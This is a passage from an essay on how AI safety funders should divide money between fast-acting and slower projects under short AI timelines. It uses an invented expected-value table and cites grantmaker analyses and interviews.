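
### Fast-acting work

If advanced AI arrives in 2027, a new research field or a student who has just started a doctorate will contribute little. Forethought expects that a lack of talent would then limit AI safety work more than a lack of money, and that there would be few good ways to spend tens of billions of dollars. Short timelines therefore reduce what most safety money can achieve.

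Short timelines can raise the value of work that takes effect within months, because governments will have done less to prepare and a faster transition is probably more dangerous. Security is an obvious candidate, since protection against model theft helps as soon as it is in place. In policy, Founders Pledge describes a grant for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge argues that defending them during a politically vulnerable period costs far less than rebuilding them later.

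*We need unhobbled donors*, written before the US midterm elections of November 2026, argues that individuals have an advantage in such work. They can pay for lobbying without a tax deduction, which many foundations can't or won't do, and can support evaluators that refuse money from AI companies. Direct gifts to a political campaign are capped at $7,000 per donor, so a large group of small donors can give a campaign more than one billionaire can give it directly. The essay says good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. Six months is a tenth of a five-year plan, but nearly half of the time from now to the end of 2027.

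Acting quickly also has drawbacks. A grantmaker in a hurry will fund more bad projects, and a badly designed law may be hard to change. Even when time is short, fast-acting work deserves more money only if it reduces risk by more than slower work would, after allowing for the chance that the slower work finishes too late.

### Planning for the worlds where effort matters

A funder can compare projects by multiplying the chance of each arrival date by what the project would achieve if AI arrived then. In this invented example, a fast project and a slow one cost the same, and the effects are in microdooms:

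| AI arrives around | Fast project | Slow project | Chance, short-timeline funder | Chance, long-timeline funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10 | 0 | 60% | 10% |
| 2035 | 6 | 10 | 25% | 30% |
| 2045 | 2 | 20 | 15% | 60% |
| Expected effect, short-timeline funder | 7.8 | 5.5 | | |
| Expected effect, long-timeline funder | 4.0 | 15.0 | | |

The short-timeline funder should prefer the fast project, but the slow one is still worth 70% as much. If this funder planned only for 2028, the slow project would look worthless. The opposite mistake is to plan only for a later date because it leaves more time to help, while ignoring how unlikely that date is. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder who expects AGI soon should only occasionally save money for the chance that it comes late.

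Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Two of its researchers estimated that this future is 29% or 54% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027. Very early arrival makes it more likely that a few people seize power, and arrival as late as 2045 makes it more likely that authoritarian governments lead. A donor would therefore have to reduce the risk by 29% or 54% more in the 2027 case to do as much good as in the 2035 case. The researchers warn that their estimates might have been different on another day.

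A January 2026 note concludes that experienced people who can start work immediately should focus on short timelines, while funders should focus on dates nearer 2035. But it deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. Suppose a funder's money would achieve twice as much in the 2035 case, after counting the better future. If the funder thinks 2027 is four times as likely, preparing for 2027 is still twice as valuable. The note also predates that autumn's much shorter forecasts.

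The best use of one donor's money also depends on which dates other donors are preparing for. One team at Coefficient Giving plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others prepare for a range of dates. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still wanted a balanced portfolio. In March he had worried that the AI safety community might be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. *We need unhobbled donors* argues instead that large funders move too slowly for short timelines. It cites a report that the Future of Life Institute paid out only about $30 million in 2025 from an endowment of several hundred million.
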